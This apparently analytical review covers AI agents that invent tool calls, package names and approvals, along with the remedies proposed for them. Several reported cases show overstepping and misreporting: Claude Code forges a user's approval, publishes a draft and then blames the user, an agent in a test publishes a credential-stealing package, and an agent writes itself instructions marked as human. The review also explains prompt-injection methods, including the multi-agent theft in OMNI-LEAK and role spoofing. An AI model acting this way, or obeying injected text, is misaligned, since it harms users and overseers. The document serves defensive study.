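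*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of simulated tool-use tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should complete the first but refuse or ask a question on the second. In one category, the second task lacks a necessary tool. Among the pairs in this category where the model completed the first task, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined the second every time, while GPT-5.5 declined 77.8% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 46.4%. Each category has 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted them once, so a few tasks can change these figures a lot. Results also depend on the test. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly when researchers removed a tool it needed.

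The clinic's problem is closer to another category in *AgentAbstain*, in which the user's request omits a value that the task requires. The best model there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused or asked 76.1% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so only 36.9%. The failures also include agents that stopped without explaining why, so not every failure was an invented value. Even so, today's models seem better at noticing a missing tool than a missing value such as a patient number.

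None of these studies counts how many tool calls a frontier model fabricates with reasoning on and with it off, so it is unknown whether the effect in *The Reasoning Trap* persists in frontier models.

### Training a model to decline

The most direct remedy is to reward the model for reporting that it lacks a tool. Yin and colleagues tried this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. When the necessary tool was missing, the better answer reported this and the worse one contained a made-up call and result. They also included pairs where the tool was available and the worse answer was a refusal to use it, to keep the model from becoming too passive.

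With no tool available, fabrication fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the 34.8% before any training. The score on the training task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. A sentence in the prompt forbidding tools not explicitly provided had almost no effect. The status line that Sethi and colleagues used for failed tools worked far better, perhaps because it offered an alternative to answering, whereas the prompt sentence only prohibited something. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

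Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing fabrication "unavoidably degrades utility", which is too strong a claim for an experiment with one small model and one round of preference training. In *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and also declined reliably when a tool was missing. One model can therefore do both, although that test cannot show which kind of training produces this result.

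### Remedies that move the errors

Qi and colleagues tested five published remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, tuning each with the standard tool list. Three of them retrain the model. Relign, from *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (2024), trains it to hold off when unsure, PALADIN trains it on runs with deliberately inserted faults, and Gorilla trains it to use retrieved documentation.

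The other two change the model's activations while it runs and leave its weights unchanged. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes the basic technique, which Qi and colleagues call LinSteer. It averages the model's activations over a few requests for each tool, then subtracts one tool's average from another's. Adding the difference to the activations during a new request made models switch to the other tool for 56–78% of the pairs tested. PRISMS, by Ke and colleagues, adds a detector and steers the model only when the detector predicts an error. In their own tests on six models, it reduced needless calls from 13.1% to 2.6% and raised correct calls from 68.9% to 83.1%.

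The table gives the error rates that Qi and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, using the same definitions of error as before. It includes two methods discussed below, RoTTuning and the researchers' own EscapeGuard.

| Set-up | No remedy | Five remedies | RoTTuning | EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.7% | 13.2–15.8% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Equivalent tool with another name | 50.4% | 53.3–58.9% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
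| Reworded description | 31.5% | 32.9–34.5% | 35.2% | 8.1% |
| Renamed arguments | 46.1% | 44.3–45.9% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| New name, description and arguments | 59.6% | 62.2–66.9% | 50.7% | 25.4% |
| Similar tools added | 38.0% | 40.1–42.3% | 43.1% | 24.3% |
| Average | 41.4% | 41.7–43.4% | 35.8% | 17.2% |

All five remedies reduced errors in the standard set-up and increased them in four of the other five, a pattern Qi and colleagues call hallucination escape. Across both models, the remedies lowered errors by an average of 8.0 percentage points in the standard set-up and raised them by a total of 13.5 points across the other five, or about 2.7 points each. The overall averages barely changed, and for PRISMS the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The finding is more that the remedies' benefits do not carry over to unfamiliar tools than that the remedies do harm.

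Tuning a model on a tool's name could be worthwhile for the clinic's assistant, which has one tool with a fixed name. But an agent that finds its tools through the Model Context Protocol will encounter names it wasn't tuned on.

The remedies seem to fail because they strengthen the habits. When Qi and colleagues repeated the hidden-list test, the models used their preferred tool names more often after every remedy, and the remedies that increased this most also raised the average error rate most. They tested the link directly by splitting LinSteer's adjustment on Llama-3.1-8B into a part aligned with the habit and a remainder. Applying only the remainder kept most of the improvement on the standard list and lowered the average error rate by 0.5 points, whereas the full adjustment raised it by 0.7. This is better evidence than the correlation, though it covers only one method on one model.

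Training on more varied tools helps somewhat. RoTTuning, which trains a model on altered tool and argument names, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 50.4% to 35.3% when names changed. But the trained model did worse than the original when descriptions changed or similar tools were present, neither of which its training had covered.

### EscapeGuard

Qi and colleagues' own remedy, EscapeGuard, makes the model give more weight to the tool list it actually has. As a language model writes, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. EscapeGuard first records which tokens in the input belong to the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. A probe then scores how strongly the current tools conflict with the model's habits. If the score is 0.6 or lower, EscapeGuard does nothing. Above that, it adds this amount to the attention scores of the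 relevant tokens, in a few of the model's layers:

`1.8 × (conflict score − 0.6) / 0.4`

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. A conflict score of 0.8 adds 0.9 to a token's score, which makes its weight about 2.5 times as large relative to unboosted tokens. The maximum conflict score of 1 makes it about six times as large. While the model chooses a tool, the boost applies to all the tools' names and descriptions. Once the model has written a tool's name, the boost moves to that tool's schema.

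EscapeGuard reduced errors in all six set-ups and brought the error rate after a name change close to the standard rate. It also lowered the average error rate of newer models, from 23.6% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 21.2% to 11.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash. It slowed the models it was timed on by 4–6%. It was less effective on 348 tasks where no available tool fitted. Llama-3.1-8B still made a call in 29.6% of them, down from 41.3%.

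The comparison with the five older remedies is somewhat uneven, because they were trained only on the standard list, while EscapeGuard's probes were trained on requests with renamed tools and reworded descriptions, much like those in the test. This probably matters little, because applying the boost to every request, with no probe, still lowered the average for the two main models to 19.6%, compared with 16.4% for the full method and about 40% with no remedy.

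In the same set of checks, boosting randomly chosen tokens lowered the average to 23.9%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right ones. Perhaps tool definitions fill so much of the input that randomly chosen tokens often fall within them. Until someone tests this, it remains partly unclear why EscapeGuard works.

Qi and colleagues have not tested EscapeGuard in multi-turn conversations, with tool lists that change during use, or with large tool libraries. EscapeGuard requires access to a model's activations and attention scores, so developers who use a closed model through an API cannot install it. Each new version of a model needs new probes, which take 15–25 minutes to train.

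EscapeGuard does little to prevent wrong values. In a further test, the researchers kept each tool's name but changed the required format of its arguments, for example by splitting a date into three numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, EscapeGuard reduced calls that broke the schema from 19.4% to 10.3%, but calls with a wrong value in a valid argument fell only from 12.8% to 12.1%. More attention to the schema could not give the clinic's assistant John Doe's number, because the schema does not contain it.

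## When does a fabrication expose data?

An invented patient number exposes a record only if it belongs to a real patient and the software that runs the call doesn't check whether John Doe may see that patient's record. The table shows what he would receive in each case.

| Number in the call | Tool does not check his rights | Tool checks his rights |
|---|---|---|
| "1", which happens to be his own | His own record | His own record |
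| "2", another patient's | A stranger's record | A refusal |
| "90417", nobody's | An empty result | A refusal or an empty result |

Only one of these outcomes exposes data. An empty result can mislead people, as the invented station name did at Siemens, but it reveals none.

How often an invented number matches a patient depends on how the clinic numbers its patients. If 5,000 patients are numbered 1 to 5,000, almost any small number will match one. If each patient has a random ten-digit number, a random guess has a 1 in 2 million chance of matching one. Models don't guess at random, but the values they probably produce most often, such as a run of consecutive digits, are unlikely to be in use. Random numbers protect only against invented numbers, so a call still works if the model finds another patient's number in a document and uses it.

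There are few confirmed cases in which a model made up part of a call and so exposed someone's data to the wrong person, and none of the incidents below is one. The best-documented leaks by agents seem to have involved no fabrication. This is only weak evidence that such breaches are rare, because a call for patient 2 looks normal in the clinic's logs, and John Doe may not realise he is reading somebody else's results.

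### Arguments that widen access

A model can also invent an argument that gives it more access than the schema describes. Suppose the clinic's function accepts an argument, left over from testing, that makes it return every patient's history. The schema doesn't mention this argument, but a model might guess its name.

In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested how often models supply arguments that a tool's schema doesn't list. They wrote schemas for six imaginary tools, which managed files, queried a database, ran code, sent messages, looked up users and reported the weather. All except the weather tool had risky hidden arguments, which the schema left out but the imaginary server would accept. The message tool's hidden arguments could add a blind copy, forward the message or attach the conversation. The test requests called for these hidden abilities. In one, the user wanted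 a copy of a chat sent to a backup address without the other person knowing.

The researchers ran 16 models on the six tools, with four phrasings of each request and two system prompts, for 768 runs in total. They counted a run only if the call included one of the risky hidden arguments. Guesses that matched nothing did not count, so every counted run met the first condition for an exposure. The test did not cover the second condition, because there was no server and no data.

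The rate was 0.78%, or six calls. All six came from small open models, with three from Qwen2.5-7B, two from Llama-3.1-8B and one from Qwen2.5-14B. Four of the calls were to the message tool and two to the file manager. The eight commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made none in 384 runs, but 64 of those runs used the weather tool, which had no risky argument. Even if the runs were independent, finding no such calls in the other 320 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

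Alam and colleagues also report that a stricter system prompt reduced the rate from 0.93% to 0.60%, a 35.5% reduction. If a task needed an undocumented ability, the looser prompt told the model to "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway." The stricter prompt prohibited undocumented arguments and told the model to inform the user if it could not complete the task.

Those percentages represent four and two calls. They fit totals of 432 and 336 runs, although the design implies 384 for each prompt. If the prompt made no difference, at least four of the six calls would fall under the looser prompt by chance about 47% of the time. The researchers also ran each combination only once, and three models produced all the calls, so one model's behaviour could determine the result. The stricter prompt may well help, but six calls are too few to show that. A developer who wants to rule out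 such calls can forbid extra fields in the schema and have the server reject undocumented arguments.

### The 66% figure

The same paper also reports "semantic risk" in 65.95% of runs, meaning that the model's text claimed or implied a privileged action, whatever the call itself contained. For example, a model submitted ordinary code with no hidden argument but told the user that the code would run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that keeps it away from other files.

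To measure this, the researchers searched each response for phrases such as "bypass" and "private data," then had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses that contained them. The resulting labels agreed well with human labels on 100 responses, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

Even so, the figure is a poor guide to how often models behave unsafely. The users asked for the privileged action, and the looser prompt told the model to attempt it anyway, so a model that described doing so was largely following instructions. That doesn't fully explain the figure, which rose slightly under the stricter prompt, from 64.6% to 67.3%. But the results for the code tool suggest a problem with the measure, because every response for that tool counted as risky, from all 16 models and under both prompts. Either no model ever simply declined, even when the prompt told it to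 report what it could not do, or the measure counted some refusals as risky, which could happen because a refusal to run code outside the sandbox naturally contains the phrase "outside the sandbox."

A claim in the model's text also does not grant access. The server would run the code inside the sandbox regardless of the text shown to the user. The user would receive a false report, like the invented results described earlier, but no data would be transferred.

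The message tool is a partial exception. In one published example, the model used only documented arguments to send a summary of the conversation to the backup address. On a live system, that call would have moved data. But the user had requested it, and the model invented only the assurance that the other participants would not be notified.

### Permission that nobody gave

Many agents ask for approval before they publish, delete or send something. If the model makes up the approval, it can use a real tool with valid arguments to do something the user never agreed to.

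In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) reports two such cases with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Neither did lasting harm. In the first, Dwyer asked the agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos. The agent found five, wrote a message in Dwyer's voice saying that the typos were intentional and that it should deploy the article, and then published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent insisted that the message had come from Dwyer. In the second, the agent asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for flights, then answered its own question as Dwyer and stopped.

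*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects several reports of similar behaviour from other people. One user said that Claude had told itself to shut down a machine with an H100, an expensive AI chip, and then attributed the instruction to the user. Another posted a transcript in which Claude asked whether it should commit its progress (save its changes to the project's history) and then treated its own question as approval. These are anecdotes, so we can't estimate from them how often this happens.

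Dwyer thinks the harness is probably at fault. If the software labels some of the model's internal text as coming from the user, that would explain why the model so confidently attributes the text to the user. Even a model that followed its role labels correctly would make this mistake. But readers of the post described similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. They also noticed that the problem tends to appear in long conversations, near the limit of how much text the model can process. Both observations suggest that the model is at fault. A language model can write a plausible user's reply as easily as its own, and it might then treat that reply as the user's.

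The raw message log could settle the question for a given incident. If the invented approval has the role "user," the harness mislabelled it; if it has the role "assistant," the model misattributed its own words. A screenshot of the conversation usually cannot show the role. Neither of Dwyer's posts includes a response from Anthropic.

Dwyer rightly objects that telling users to give agents less access, a common reply, does not explain the bug, but access does determine the damage. Dwyer was running the agent with its permission prompts switched off, so the only approval it needed was a message in the conversation, which the model could write itself. If the harness requires the user to click a button and records the click itself, an invented "yes" in the text does not trigger the action. This works whether the fault lies in the harness's labels or in the model, as long as the button is separate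 from both.

### Package names that an attacker can register

An invented patient number either matches a patient or doesn't. With software packages, an attacker can create the match afterwards.

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither reviews first-time uploads. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The code runs with the access of whoever installed it, which on a developer's computer often includes access to passwords and keys.

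Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate was almost the same as the best 2024 model's, so commercial models had improved little. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, had a rate of 4.8%, within the range of the four commercial ones. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a package published under one of those names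 could reach users of several companies' models.

Churilov then found that someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%, over about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The number of malicious packages is uncertain because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

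These figures come from models that wrote code without tools. An agent might invent fewer package names because it can look a package up before installing it, but each invented name might do more damage because the agent can run the installation itself.

Checking that a package exists may not help much, either, because, as with patient 2, the check cannot establish that it is the right one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, checked four names that a research paper had given as examples of invented packages and found that all four existed on PyPI. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `tabula`, which formats text tables and has not changed since 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages.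 Churilov's rates leave out such names because they count only packages that did not exist when the model named them.

The problem also affects code repositories. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models given only a project's name gave the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular projects.

### What agents have installed

The best-documented invented package involving agents is `react-codeshift`, a name that seems to combine two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a set of 47 agent skills (instruction files for AI agents) that a language model had written in October 2025. People copied the files without checking them, and by January 2026 the name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories.

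Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name with a harmless package before an attacker could, so nobody was harmed. The package got about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners and mirrors fetch new packages. Downloads of an unused package usually then drop to zero, but this one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skill files, which is plausible, although a download count does not identify who made the request.

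The agents that tried to install `react-codeshift` were following written instructions, and they correctly copied a name that another model had invented. Better detection of those agents' own fabrications would therefore not have helped.

A larger experiment shows that agents do install unfamiliar packages inside companies. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. Many of the sites had documentation files meant for AI agents, and 120 of these files pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed.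 Records of the programs that had started the installations showed that the agents included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

This is strong evidence that agents act on documentation without checking it, but it does not show how many of the package names came from a model. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* points out that the companies might also have made copying errors, or renamed or abandoned the packages.

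Attackers have published many malicious packages under plausible names, but it is hard to show that a victim got the name from a model. Particle News' *Researchers Uncover PhantomRaven Campaign Flooding npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* summarises a 2025 report by Koi Security. The packages stole passwords and keys and were downloaded more than 86,000 times. Some had names that coding assistants might suggest, but the download total does not show how many people were affected or where they found the names. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, published in August 2026, describes another campaign but, despite its title, leaves open whether the attackers used names that a model would invent or random ones.

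The closest reported case is a near miss. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn, and that an attacker had already registered the package with malicious code. Softjourn requires staff to check any package an AI recommends. The engineer saw that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. The account comes from another company, Workloft, which uses it to argue for controls on installation.

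In one case, an unclaimed package name did lead to stolen credentials, but an AI agent was the attacker. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a test in which Claude found a document that referred to a package missing from PyPI, then published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. In the roughly one hour it was available, 15 real systems downloaded it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages, and Claude's code took credentials from that system. A fabricated recommendation did not cause this breach, because the name came from the test document and the scanner would have installed the package under any name.

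### Leaks without a fabrication

Agents have also exposed data without an attacker and, as far as the reports show, without the model making anything up. The largest example is *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 investigation by the security company Glow. It found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. The images showed customers' billing records, unreleased products and a financial company's screens for moving money.

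In these cases, a developer asked an agent to change how a program looked and to attach screenshots for colleagues to review. GitHub's website lets people attach images to a private code review, but the text commands that agents usually use had no equivalent. The agents therefore put the images in a public repository and linked to them. At one software company, more than a dozen agents adopted this method as a standard skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

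Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Opus 5. The agent worked out that reviewers would not see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one. Every name and argument in its calls was real. The developer was entitled to see the screenshots and to create public repositories, so a check on either right would have allowed the calls. The mistake was combining the two, which made private images public. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots this way. Agents found the program themselves at several large companies, but people may have chosen it elsewhere.

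*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in November, reports a smaller case in which a coding assistant leaked live passwords during a routine code review. When the assistant could not find a configuration file, it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords. It read far more than it needed, but it did not invent a file or a password. TechRadar, which published the story, tagged it with the name of a security product, NordLayer AI Scout, so the account may come from a vendor. The headline also relies on the assistant's confession, which is weak evidence by itself, since Dwyer's agent was just as confident when it blamed Dwyer.

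GitGuardian, which searches public code for exposed passwords and keys, found them in 3.2% of the commits Claude Code helped with in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. These figures do not separate the agent's mistakes from the developer's, and GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool for the difference because developers still decide what to publish.

False information from an agent may have contributed to a leak at Meta in March 2026. Sumsub's *Rogue AI Agent at Meta Triggers Security Incident After Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) traces the story to an internal Meta report that the news site The Information had seen. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer followed the flawed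 advice, which let employees see sensitive data they were not authorised to access. Meta rated the incident at its second most serious level.

Down (2026), in *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, also reports that the engineer's actions caused the exposure and that Meta confirmed the leak. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* instead attributes the exposure to the content of the post. It adds that the exposure lasted two hours and that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

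If the first version is right, the agent's bad advice was the closest thing to a fabrication in the incident, but a person carried it out. The agent's own unauthorised action was posting an answer. Checks on its tool calls could have blocked the post, but the engineer could still have made the same change after reading the advice elsewhere.

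## How does text that an agent reads take control of it?

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Both attacks work because software mixes trusted and untrusted text.

An injection is direct if the attacker types it into the agent, and indirect if the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will read it. At the clinic, a direct attacker would be John Doe himself, trying to get the assistant to ignore its standing instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when people assumed that a language model's attacker was also its user. They found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, followed instructions on a web page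 that were invisible to human readers. They compared a model that processes untrusted text to a computer that runs a stranger's code.

Direct and indirect injections differ in whose access the attacker uses. A direct injection uses the attacker's own account, so if the clinic's tool checked John Doe's rights, nothing he typed would get him patient 2's record. An indirect injection uses the account of a victim who is entitled to the data, so the same check lets the agent's call through.

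### Ways in

Any text the agent reads can carry an injection. Greshake and colleagues listed web pages, social media posts, emails, documents and code in public repositories, as well as text that users copy from an attacker's website and paste into the chat. An attacker can send an email straight to the victim, but has to wait for an agent to find a web page.

Web pages have become riskier now that agents click as well as read. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a browser agent whose user wanted only a summary of a page about a billing export. A note on the page described an access request as holding up the work. The agent followed a link to a genuine consent page and approved access for an outside program. Because the browser was logged in as the user, the approval counted as the user's.

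Tool descriptions can also take control of an agent. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, February 2026) describes malicious tools whose descriptions present them as a useful step before or after a popular tool. The agent then runs the malicious tool too, and data passes through it. The researchers tested the attack against 66 real tools from two widely used agent frameworks, and it worked against at least 75% of them. In 72% of those cases, the malicious tool could also collect private data. The 66 tools were the targets, so these figures don't mean that most published tools are malicious. The attack only works if a developer has already installed the malicious tool.

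Some agents also save notes for later conversations. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injection can get the model to copy the planted text into this memory. The agent then reads the text again in the next conversation, even if the user never reopens the original page.

### From one agent to the next

Agents can also receive planted text from other agents. Many companies now divide work among several agents, and one of them, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the rest. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *OMNI-LEAK*, with a database agent and an email agent. The database had a public table and a private table of employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the logged-in user was allowed to see it, a check the clinic's tool lacked.

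An attacker without that right would get nothing by asking. The researchers therefore put an instruction in a text field of the public table and had a privileged user ask an ordinary question, such as which department an employee worked in. When the attack succeeded, the database agent read the field, fetched the social security numbers and instructed the orchestrator to send them to an outside address, which the orchestrator did through the email agent. The attacker wrote only one piece of text and had no contact with the orchestrator or the email agent.

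Naik and colleagues made 3,000 attempts on each of five models. The table gives the average number of user questions per successful theft, with ranges across three database sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database's layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts |
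| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Claude Sonnet 4 did leak data in a variant without an email agent, where the planted text told the database agent to copy the private data into the public table. It leaked once in every 78 to 500 questions, depending on the size of the database.

Attacks still succeeded when only the orchestrator used a more cautious model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the other agents, data theft succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the text Claude received gave little sign of an attack.

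These are all 2025 models, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could get text into the table. But they point out that even a rate of one in 500 isn't very reassuring, since a company of 100 people could reach 500 questions within five days if each person asked one a day.

### One stream of text

According to Willison, prompt injection works because language models will follow any instruction that reaches them, since all their input is first "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The role labels are part of that sequence too, so the model has to learn to treat text differently depending on its label.

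The role label is reliable. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain that the software separates messages with special tokens that cannot occur inside a message. If an attacker types text that looks like one of these markers, the software turns it into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always identify the source of a passage by looking back to the last real marker and reading the role next to it, which even a network with two layers could do.

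Edelman and colleagues attribute large models' failure to rely on the labels that mark text as a user message or a tool result to the training data. In normal conversations, the style and layout of a text match its label. A model can therefore identify the source from any of the three, and nothing in the data forces it to learn to use the label, the only one an attacker can't fake. The three give different answers only when somebody makes a tool result look like a user's message, and the model may never have seen that in training.

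### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activations to see which cue has the most influence. For each model, they placed a copy of 250 passages of ordinary web text under each role label: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning, which many models keep separate from their answers. They then trained probes, like those that Qi and colleagues used to detect habits, to predict the label from the activations. A probe gives each token a probability for every role. Because the copies contained the same words, the probes could learn only how the labels changed the activations.

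The researchers next applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning under the correct labels. It scored 83% with all the labels removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user input. Under that user label, it scored only 2% as user text. The model's reasoning has a distinctive clipped style, and this style seems to have the same internal effect as the label.

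The 85% comes from one conversation with one model. Ye and colleagues also ran a test with 200 conversations and four open models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Correctly labelled user messages scored between 84% and 99.7% as user text, depending on the model. The same messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when the researchers relabelled them as tool output. An indirect injection similarly sounds like a user but arrives in a tool result.

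The researchers also tested whether an agent is more likely to obey a command when this confusion is stronger. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page while its workspace contained a file of fake passwords. Every page contained the same planted command to send the file out, but the researchers wrote 212 versions of the text around it, some presenting the command as the user's and others as a tool's. They made 1,000 attempts and sorted them into groups by how strongly the command registered as user text before the agent responded. The agent sent out the file in 2% of the attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

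### What the correlation leaves open

The surrounding text might have raised the score and also helped the attack for some other reason, for example by making the command stand out from the page. When Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed, each increase of ten percentage points in the score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. But they could not rule out every other explanation, and gpt-oss-20b is easier to attack than the other models. In an earlier test with ordinary injections, it sent out the file 26% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the others.

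Experiments by Ye and colleagues come closer to showing a cause. They disguised planted text as a model's own reasoning, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they rewrote the text in plainer language without changing its argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) altered the activations directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they identified the direction that separates text the model should obey from text it should treat as data. Pushing the activations towards "data" reduced successful attacks from 46% to 26% without affecting ordinary tasks. The signal therefore influences behaviour, but more than half of the attacks that had worked still did. A probe could also read the signal in earlier layers, but changing it there had almost no effect on which tool the model chose, so a probe can find information that the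 model isn't yet using.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted version of the role measure on two other open models, using 2,000 injections for each. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen injection above a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4 for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. This supports the link between confusion and success, though only weakly on Gemma. A measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 on Qwen3.6 and 0.89 on Gemma 4.

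Misperception can't explain every successful injection. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

Edelman and colleagues also disagree with Ye and colleagues about the effect of style. They gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked whether a passage came from a tool. Imitation message markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but text that only sounded like another role hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more easily fooled by how text sounded. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of cue gave it little or no protection against the other, which may be why models that have learned to resist familiar injections still fall for new ones.

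In one set of simulated office tasks, attacks that combined both cues got six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to carry out planted requests between 63% and 104% as often as the same requests from the real user. The test favoured the attacker because it let any characters through, whereas some real tools filter them.

Edelman and colleagues call the earlier probes an "inconsistent" tool, and got better results by training probes on whole made-up conversations instead of single messages. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact percentages from Ye and colleagues, although both groups agree that models often misidentify the source of a passage.

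Labels do have some effect. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes tests on nine models, which pointed out a wrong claim from their own thoughts much more often when researchers presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Ye and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that sounding like a role is "indistinguishable from being one", because the label is one of several cues that models use, and the only one an attacker can't forge.

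### When a model mistakes its own words for the user's

Role confusion might also explain the cases in which Claude made up a user's approval and then acted on it. In a similar case that Young reported on the forum LessWrong, Claude Code was monitoring training runs in a loop and sometimes wrote itself instructions, marked them as coming from a human and followed them. Some of these instructions changed how it monitored the runs.

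In an informal write-up of their paper, Ye and colleagues give this behaviour as an example of role confusion. The explanation is plausible, because a message that sounds like a user and states that it comes from one has both of the features that made planted text register as user text in their experiments. But they rely on reports from users for this claim. Their experiments put user-sounding text under a tool label and never under the assistant's own label, as these cases would require.

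In the closest test, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical text in an assistant, user or system message in 25 open models. In 13 of the models, text labelled as the model's own produced clearly distinct internal activations. Seven of those 13 could also recognise the text as theirs when asked who had written it, and none of the other 12 could. The researchers then edited the activations of six of those seven. Removing the distinctive activation pattern made the models stop recognising their own messages. Adding it to a user's message made them more likely to claim that message as their own, though the size of this effect varied a lot.

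This shows that some models barely distinguish their own messages from other messages, and that in others the distinction depends on a signal that can be changed. But Li and colleagues varied only the label, not the text, so they did not test what happens when a model's own message sounds like a user's. They also had no access to Claude's activations. None of these studies tests whether role confusion causes a model to mistake its own words for the user's. Dwyer first suspected that the harness had put the wrong label on the text, in which case the model may not have been confused.

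Agents may also make the opposite mistake and treat a user's idea as their own. *XYEval* (2026) reports that when a user's request contained misleading advice, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 became more than twice as likely to present that advice as their own idea. This is weak evidence of confusion, because an agent that writes "I think" may still have kept track of where the idea came from.
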